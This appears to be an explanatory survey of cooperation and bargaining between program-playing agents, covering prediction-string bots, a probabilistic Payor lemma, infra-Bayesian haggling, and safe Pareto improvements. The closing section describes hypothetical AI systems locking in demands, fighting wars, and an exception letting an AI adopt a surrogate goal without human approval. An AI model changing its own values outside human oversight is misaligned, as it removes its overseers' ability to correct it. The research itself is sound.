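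*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* tries to give agents that rely on predictions the robust cooperation that proof-based agents got from Löb's theorem. NicerBot already cooperates using predictions, but the post's version, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, isn't a best reply to itself, because in the running game an opponent does best against it by cooperating with probability 1 − ε. NicerBot also has no obvious extension that would, like PrudentBot, exploit an agent that always cooperates.

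In the new framework, each player receives a single prediction, written as a string of Cs (cooperate) and Ds (defect). The first letter is what the opponent will do. The second is what the opponent predicts the player will do, the third is what the opponent predicts that the player predicts, and so on. The string can stop at any point or be empty.

The procedure for working out how two players behave starts by choosing one at random and giving it an empty prediction. Its answer goes to the other player as a one-letter prediction. The first player then receives both letters, most recent first, and so on forever. The long-run frequencies of the letters determine the predictions and each player's probability of cooperating. The final predictions are empty with probability 0, so a player's answer to an empty prediction has no direct effect on what it does. But many sets of predictions may be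 consistent with the two programs, and the answers to empty and very short predictions select one of them.

ProbabilisticFairBot, the framework's version of FairBot, answers C to an empty prediction and otherwise copies the first letter. Two copies produce CCCC… and always cooperate. If both answered D to an empty prediction, they would produce DDDD… and always defect. These are the two extremes of the continuum of fixed points for matching players. If one player answers C to an empty prediction and the other answers D, whichever goes first sets the pattern, so each cooperates half the time on average. The calculation amounts to an imaginary repeated game in which ProbabilisticFairBot plays tit for tat and never cooperates more often than its opponent.

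ProbabilisticPrudentBot also uses the later letters. It defects if the string begins with CDC, because the opponent will then cooperate despite predicting defection, as a constant cooperator would. To set up this test, it defects when the string has at most one letter and cooperates when it has two or three. Two copies produce DDCCCC… and settle into cooperation. A match with ProbabilisticFairBot also settles into cooperation. Against a constant cooperator, it soon defects every time.

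The results can be fragile. Suppose ProbabilisticFairBot plays an opponent that copies it but defects one time in a million. Eventually the opponent defects, both players copy that defection from then on, and the long-run probability of cooperation is 0. According to the post, outcomes don't vary continuously with strategies, so in other games there may be no Nash equilibrium between players who choose programs of this kind. The post does not generalise the results to other games or fully prove that the frequencies converge, and leaves both to later work.

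A commenter raised two further objections. The first is that no algorithm can work out the result for every pair of allowed strategies, even though each strategy reads only a limited number of letters. For any computer program, a player could cooperate exactly when that program stops in fewer steps than the prediction string has letters. If the program stops, the player needs to read only that far, and if it never stops, the player always defects. Working out the long-run result would therefore settle whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. The commenter expected the problem to disappear if players had to use strategies with a provable limit on how many letters they read.

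The second objection is that real agents would have to calculate the predictions themselves. An opponent could behave like ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string but defect on infinite ones. To guard against this, each agent would need a proof that the other follows the framework and reads a limited number of letters. Two agents could find such proofs using Löb's theorem, but then they could have used the theorem to cooperate directly.

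### Belief in place of proof

Another way to combine predictions with proof-based cooperation is to change the meaning of □x. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* reads □x as "x has a probability above some fixed level c" instead of "x has a proof". Löb's theorem fails under this reading because its proof has to combine beliefs. With c = 0.9, two statements can each be more than 90% likely while the chance that both are true is only a little above 80%.

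Payor's lemma avoids this problem. Its proof has to go from belief in x to belief in the weaker statement □x → x, which is always at least as likely as x. The lemma therefore still holds, so agents could cooperate when they are confident enough that the group is trustworthy, without having to prove it.

The doubtful part is the system, which has to reason about its own probabilities. The post shows that the axioms used in the proof are consistent, but only by assigning probability 1 to everything, including falsehoods. It leaves open whether they remain consistent alongside the other usual rules of probability. A follow-up, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, derives the lemma in an existing probabilistic logic, but its author added a note in 2024 saying that the framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally.

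### Learning to agree by haggling

If nobody supplies predictions, agents might learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict an opponent only if it gives some initial probability to what the opponent does. This is difficult when the opponent is as complex as the agent and is also learning. *Fixed points in mortal population games* cites a proof by John Nachbar that, roughly, players with a sufficiently rich set of strategies can't all predict their opponents and also play best replies to those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues overcome this problem with a reflective oracle.

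*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy's, objects that the oracle's fixed point is chosen arbitrarily and that all the agents must use the same one. It instead uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. *Fixed points in mortal population games* compares such hypotheses to Newton's laws, which predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather.

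In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a machine with finitely many states. For each state and each action by the agent, it lists the moves the other players might make. Any move that isn't on the list refutes the hypothesis. The value of a hypothesis is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. One hypothesis allows every move, so no move can refute it. In the running game its value is 0, which the agent can guarantee by defecting.

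Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, and then does the following:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Find those with the highest value.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to the prior probabilities.
4. Work out the best strategy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the strategy until a move refutes the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

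In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start with the hypothesis that the other always cooperates. If that were true, an agent could earn 2 per round by defecting, so both defect, and the first round refutes both hypotheses. They then try slightly less optimistic hypotheses, such as that the other cooperates in all but a few rounds, and those fail too. Each agent gradually lowers its demand until the two demands are compatible.

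Even if their demands are compatible, the agents must also start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, under which the others will play their part in an efficient outcome once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves, for as long as the agent plays its own part. A password hypothesis predicts nothing while the agent is entering the password. Suppose agent 1 tries the password C, D while agent 2 tries D, C, D. In round 3, agent 1 expects cooperation but sees the last D of agent 2's password, so it gives up its hypothesis. If both passwords had ended in the same round, both agents would have cooperated from then on, and neither would have had a reason to stop.

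### What haggling guarantees

The post proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the value of that hypothesis in the long run. The agent always follows the remaining hypothesis with the highest value, so a false one either yields that value or is soon ruled out. The agent may fall short in some rounds, but at most about the number of hypotheses times the number of states in the largest one. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states, that is about 11,000 rounds, which hardly matter to a patient agent. A second result extends the guarantee to every hypothesis of this type by enlarging the agent's set of hypotheses as it becomes more patient.

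Since the hypothesis that allows every move is always true, a patient agent can't do noticeably worse than its guaranteed payoff. The proof requires hypotheses that the agent can always restart. This requirement excludes an opponent that defects forever after a single defection, because an agent that first tested a more ambitious hypothesis would lose its chance to cooperate.

The post conjectures, without proof, that in games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, such as the stag hunt, agents with enough passwords of varied lengths will almost certainly reach that outcome. The informal argument is that there are far more passwords to try than ways for the agents' timing to be out of step. If hypotheses have up to 30 states and half the prior probability is on passwords, two agents have about 60² = 3,600 timing combinations to get through and on the order of 2³⁰, or a billion, passwords to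 try.

For two-player games in general, the conjecture is that the agents end up either close to a Pareto optimum or with one of them at its guaranteed payoff, depending partly on their priors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, similar agents should reach (1, 1). An agent with slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than its opponent lowers its demand sooner and gets somewhat less. If it has far fewer, it may end up with 0 while its opponent gets 0 or 1.5. The procedure therefore rewards stubbornness and has nothing like Yudkowsky's penalty to discourage it.

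With three players, haggling can end inefficiently even if everyone is equally stubborn. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. With any other demands, nobody gets anything. All three start at 3 and come down at about the same rate, so Alice and Bob meet at 2. The result is (2, 2, 0), although all three would have done better with (3, 3, 1). Reaching that outcome would have required Charlie to come down to 1 while Alice and Bob were still asking for 3.

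In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy described the argument for convergence as quite informal and said there wasn't even a rigorous conjecture yet. Kosoy stated that two-player games always have at least one efficient outcome of the kind haggling could settle on, but didn't know whether this holds for more players.

### Visibility and guarantees

The procedure with the most general proof of efficiency also requires the agents to see the most:

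| Method | What the agents must see | What is established | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out cells | each other's strategies and utilities, and a shared lottery | the last cell is Pareto optimal among cells in any finite game | efficiency in the game itself |
| Prediction strings | accurate predictions, including the opponent's predictions | particular agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and resist exploitation | other games, and a source of predictions |
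| Haggling | past moves and their own payoffs | a patient agent gets at least the value of any true hypothesis it has | a proof of efficiency, even for two players |

Haggling is the only one of the three that works without access to the other agents' programs or predictions of them, but it needs a long series of games with the same opponents. Kosoy hopes to extend it to single games between agents that can read each other's source code. The commenter who found the flaw in the cell procedure suggested designing proof-based agents that could carry out the procedure using Löb's theorem. This would bring cooperative oracles closer to the agreements that FairBots reach.

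## What limits the loss when the agents' demands are incompatible?

Agents that bargain over many rounds can lower their demands after a refusal, but players who submit programs for a single game can't revise them. The two programs may make incompatible demands even if each allows some efficient agreement. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the resulting loss by changing what happens when bargaining fails, without changing what either side demands.

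### Two assistants and one meeting

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate the problem with a Scheduling Game. Two people have AI assistants choose a time to meet, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
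| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 expects one of two programs from player 2. The first always chooses slot 2, and the second chooses slot 1 if player 1's program is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. If the second program has probability b, submitting "always slot 1" earns player 1 an average of 3b. Any other program earns at most 1, because both of player 2's programs would then choose slot 2. Player 1 therefore does best with "always slot 1" if b is above 1/3.

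Player 2 may reason in the same way and submit "always slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots and both players get 0. Each program was the best choice given its player's beliefs, so the outcome is what DiGiovanni and colleagues call a subjective equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs can be wrong. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help here because neither program uses it.

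### A less harmful version of the conflict

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced safe Pareto improvements with a story about two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only its leader. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5. Sending an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both do, with these payoffs:

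| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country sends an army, conflicting demands no longer cause a war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs stay the same.

The countries leave the decision to expert representatives and can't say how likely each outcome is, but they can instruct the representatives to send no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face the original game with different labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions (worse than some other action whatever the other players do), that removing such actions doesn't affect play, and that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Representatives who would have gone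 to war now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1. Otherwise, the payoffs are unchanged.

The representatives must use the false value of −3 for the bargaining to stay the same. If they used the true value of 1, each would do best to demand, whatever the other did, and the result would always be (1, 1). A country that would otherwise have got 2 would be worse off. Each country's instructions must also take effect only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an undefended neighbour.

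A new game for the representatives is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much from it, however the representatives play, as long as the assumptions about them hold. The players don't need to estimate the risk of war to know that they gain. If the representatives played the symmetric equilibrium, each would make a demand with probability 1/4, so war would follow with probability 1/16, and the SPI would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

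### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to players who do have probabilistic beliefs and who submit programs. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which can be any program the player might otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces inefficient outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
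2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' replacement rules to that outcome. A rule may never leave either player worse off.
4. If both rules give the same outcome, play the corresponding action. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, the default programs could be "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". If both rules replace a mismatch with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. Both programs still make their original demands and switch to slot 3 only after those demands clash.

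A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming the player is certain that, when no renegotiation takes place, the other program will respond to the renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default alone. The player's own default likewise must not depend on whether its opponent is willing to renegotiate. Adding renegotiation then either changes nothing or makes both players better off, so it can't lower the player's expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

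The players still need to choose the same replacement for a mismatch. If player 1's rule replaces it with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, both players get 0 again. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this difficulty, the SPI selection problem, which looks like a repeat of the original bargaining problem.

### The minimum-payoff guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program accept a set of replacements for the default outcome. If the sets overlap, a shared selection function picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

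Suppose the players can also use lotteries over the slots, and player 1 accepts any replacement that gives player 2 at most 1. This set includes (1, 1) and player 1's favourite outcome, (3, 1). If player 2 accepts (3, 1), the selection function must choose it, because nothing else in player 1's set is as good for both players. If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the best outcome in the overlap is (1, 1). Accepting this set therefore protects player 1 from getting 0 and still allows it to get 3.

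Adding an outcome to a fixed set can leave a player worse off. If player 1 had planned to accept only a lottery worth (2, 0.8), adding (1, 1) would help against an opponent who refused that lottery. But if the opponent accepted both, the selection function might choose (1, 1), and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2. The programs therefore choose their sets after reading each other's rules, which lets player 1 add (1, 1) only when there would otherwise be no agreement.

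Each player's guaranteed minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the combination of these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following work by the economist Matthew Rabin. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1), (1, 3) and the lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the bound is (1, 1), which equals the payoffs from slot 3.

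The proof starts from whatever program a player was going to use:

1. Take the outcome that this program would reach against a particular opponent. Add to the player's set the outcomes that are at least as good for both and meet the player's own minimum, but raise the opponent's payoff only if it is below its minimum, and then only up to that level. After a mismatch, player 1 adds everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1).
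2. If the opponent accepts none of these outcomes, the result stays the same.
3. If the opponent accepts some of them, the result is at least as good for both players. This step requires a selection function that never makes anyone worse off when the new options are all at least as good for everyone as the old choice.
4. The addition therefore never lowers the player's expected payoff. If both players make it, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least its minimum.

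Steps 2 and 3 also require the player to be certain that the only change the opponent will make in response is to accept some of the added outcomes too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the paper, has since questioned this assumption. In its 2026 research agenda, it credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the programs offer the fallback even to opponents who bargain harder because of it. Suppose player 2 would have accepted (3, 1) for fear of getting 0. Once player 1's program is sure to fall back on (1, 1), player 2 can refuse (3, 1) and still get 1, while keeping its chance of 3 against softer opponents. Player 1's payoff then drops from 3 to 1. Making the fallback conditional on the opponent not bargaining harder seems to solve the problem, but the Center leaves the formal proof to future work.

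### Why the guarantee stops there

An even lottery between slots 1 and 2 would give the players (2, 2), twice the bound. Offering it is risky for a player who hopes the other will give way. If player 1's set includes (2, 2), a player 2 who would have settled for (3, 1) can remove (3, 1) from its own set and get 2 instead of 1, leaving player 1 with 2 instead of 3. When each player is confident enough that the other will give way, neither offers the lottery, and they end up at (1, 1).

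More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this, even if every round must make both players better off. Suppose player 1 believes that by the last of ten rounds player 2 will probably accept outcomes that give player 1 up to 2.9. Player 1 can expect (2.9, 1.1), so it has no reason to let player 2 have more than 1.1. It can meet the requirement by offering player 2 just 0.01 more each round. If player 2 has the same belief about player 1, they move from (1.01, 1.01) to (1.1, 1.1) and stop. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in bargaining games like this one, the final gain over the bound can be arbitrarily small, however many rounds there are.

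The bound can also be too low to be useful. The Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout has an efficient outcome where player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always defects, which gives player 1 −1. The bound is therefore (−1, −1), and mutual defection already gives both players more. In the desert game, an army meeting an undefended country is an efficient outcome, so the bound is −5 each and doesn't rule out a war in which each side loses 3. The bound is useful when conflict is worse for a player than their worst efficient outcome, as a mismatch is in the Scheduling Game.

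### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation requires readable programs, and the solution to the desert game requires each country to know which utilities the other's representative uses. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) ask what players can achieve with promises that an observer can check just by watching the game. A court could enforce such promises, or players could keep them to protect their reputations.

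One method is to settle the dispute on paper first. In one example, two countries can each claim all of a newly ice-free seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending a navy or by making an announcement. Each country does better by claiming only the disputed part, whatever the other does. By default, then, neither claims the whole, although a successful claim to it would be worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser.

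Instead of acting straight away, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal their choices together, then carry out a lottery over real actions that they agreed beforehand for that result:

| Written choices | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| both announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | share control with probability 0.2; otherwise a fair coin decides who gets the whole seaway |
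| navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | country 1 gets the whole seaway with probability 2/3, country 2 with probability 1/3 |
| both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | share control or fight, with equal probability |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 in the last case, which doesn't fit this formula.) The game on paper has the same structure as the default game, so the countries should make the same choices in it. No result is worse for either of them. They may still go to war, but half as often.

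This method doesn't work for the Scheduling Game. Nothing can improve on (3, 1) or (1, 3), so player 1's payoffs of 3 and 1 must both stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so the payoff for a mismatch must still be 0. More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game can't be improved by this kind of rescaling if its default play can lead to two efficient outcomes with different payoffs.

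Players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default can achieve more by promising to replace particular outcomes. If everyone can do this, an improvement exists whenever default play could lead to an inefficient outcome. Revealing a default is hard, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest it might be possible if, for example, a player had planned to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper.

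Sometimes a promise from one player is enough to make both better off. In another of their examples, each of two robots works on one of two projects. Robot 1 can also steal from a shared resource, and robot 2 can guard it. By default robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards, and the payoffs are (4, 2) if both choose project 1, (2, 4) if both choose project 2, and (1, 1) otherwise. Suppose player 1 promises that its robot will not steal and will work on the project it would have chosen anyway. Robot 2 then does better to leave the resource unguarded, and the payoffs in these three cases rise to (5, 3), (3, 5), and either (3, 2) or (2, 2). Each of player 2's payoffs is exactly 1 higher, so its robot has no reason to change projects.

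Finding an improvement can be much harder than using one. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether one exists. For an NP-complete problem, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, and an NP-hard problem is at least as difficult:

| Type of promise | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Players give up some of their actions | NP-complete |
| Players settle on paper, with lotteries | polynomial time |
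| Players settle on paper, without lotteries | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| One player replaces its default actions | NP-hard |
| All players replace default outcomes | polynomial time |

The hard cases involve searching a large game for a part with the same structure as the default game. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original problem, in which players choose new utilities for their representatives, is also NP-complete. Even checking one proposal to give up certain actions is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time.

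### Selecting a good outcome or improving a bad one

The procedures based on fair sets and stratified Pareto optima select an outcome that is efficient among those the players' strategies allow, which doesn't help if the strategies allow only bad outcomes. "Always slot 1" and "always slot 2" both correspond to valid fair sets, since a fixed response is a Kakutani map. If one player uses each, the only jointly fair outcome is the mismatch, which is automatically a stratified Pareto optimum and gives both players 0. A cooperative oracle can't help either, because neither program consults it.

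If both players had instead submitted strategies that allow an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, a shared selector could have given them 2 each. Renegotiation also works with the stubborn programs, but it guarantees only 1 each. The methods can be combined, because a renegotiation program's default can be almost any program that always halts, including a proof-based or simulation-based one. It then renegotiates only if the default fails to reach an efficient outcome.

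Renegotiation doesn't require the players to share an idea of fairness, but they must recognise each other's renegotiation programs, know all the payoffs and use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to disagree about which function to use, because they can reach any agreement under any function by narrowing their sets to that one outcome. They still have to choose the same one, much as players who compare program texts have to use the same programming language.

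The fallback also fits Yudkowsky's principle that an opponent shouldn't profit from an unfair demand. In the earlier game with efficient deals (3, 2) and (2, 3), the bound is (2, 2), the same outcome the players reached when each considered only its own favourite deal fair. Neither player gets more than it would have got by accepting the other's favourite deal.

### Reasons to decline a safe improvement

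The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. They could make their demands revocable in case of a clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

One possible safe improvement is to simulate the war and honour the result. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each side would win half the time, and fighting would cost each side 30. A real war is then worth 20 to each side on average, and a simulated one is worth 50. If the demands are already fixed, both sides gain from simulating.

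But the prospect of a simulated war may change the demands. A side facing a demand for 60 can give in and keep 40. This is better than a real war worth 20 but worse than a simulated one worth 50, so a side that would have given in may now insist on 60 as well. According to the agenda, agents can therefore be expected to decline an improvement if they think accepting it would make the other side bargain harder.

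It considers two conditions for ruling this out. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs satisfy this condition because the players choose them independently and the default demands come first. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a simulated war, satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

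An agent may also worry that an opponent who opts out will treat any willingness to accept safe improvements as a sign of weakness and demand more, without checking how the agent's program would respond. Participation independence doesn't prevent this, so the results also rely on the assumptions about beliefs. They further assume that players commit at the same time and can verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. The agenda reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but this has yet to be checked precisely.

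Surrogate goals might avoid some of the verification. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, and the successor concedes to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against the original one. If threats against the new goal are slightly easier to carry out, a threatener should prefer them, and the original goal is unharmed if bargaining fails. The other side only has to verify that the successor has the new goal.

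But the order of decisions may matter. If an agent sets its demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, it chooses those demands knowing that future threats won't hurt anything it cares about. Other agents then have reason to suspect the demands are inflated, and may refuse to redirect their threats.

Earlier decisions could also make an improvement impossible. In one of the agenda's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve the change, the system can never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements by default, but this isn't certain enough to leave to chance.
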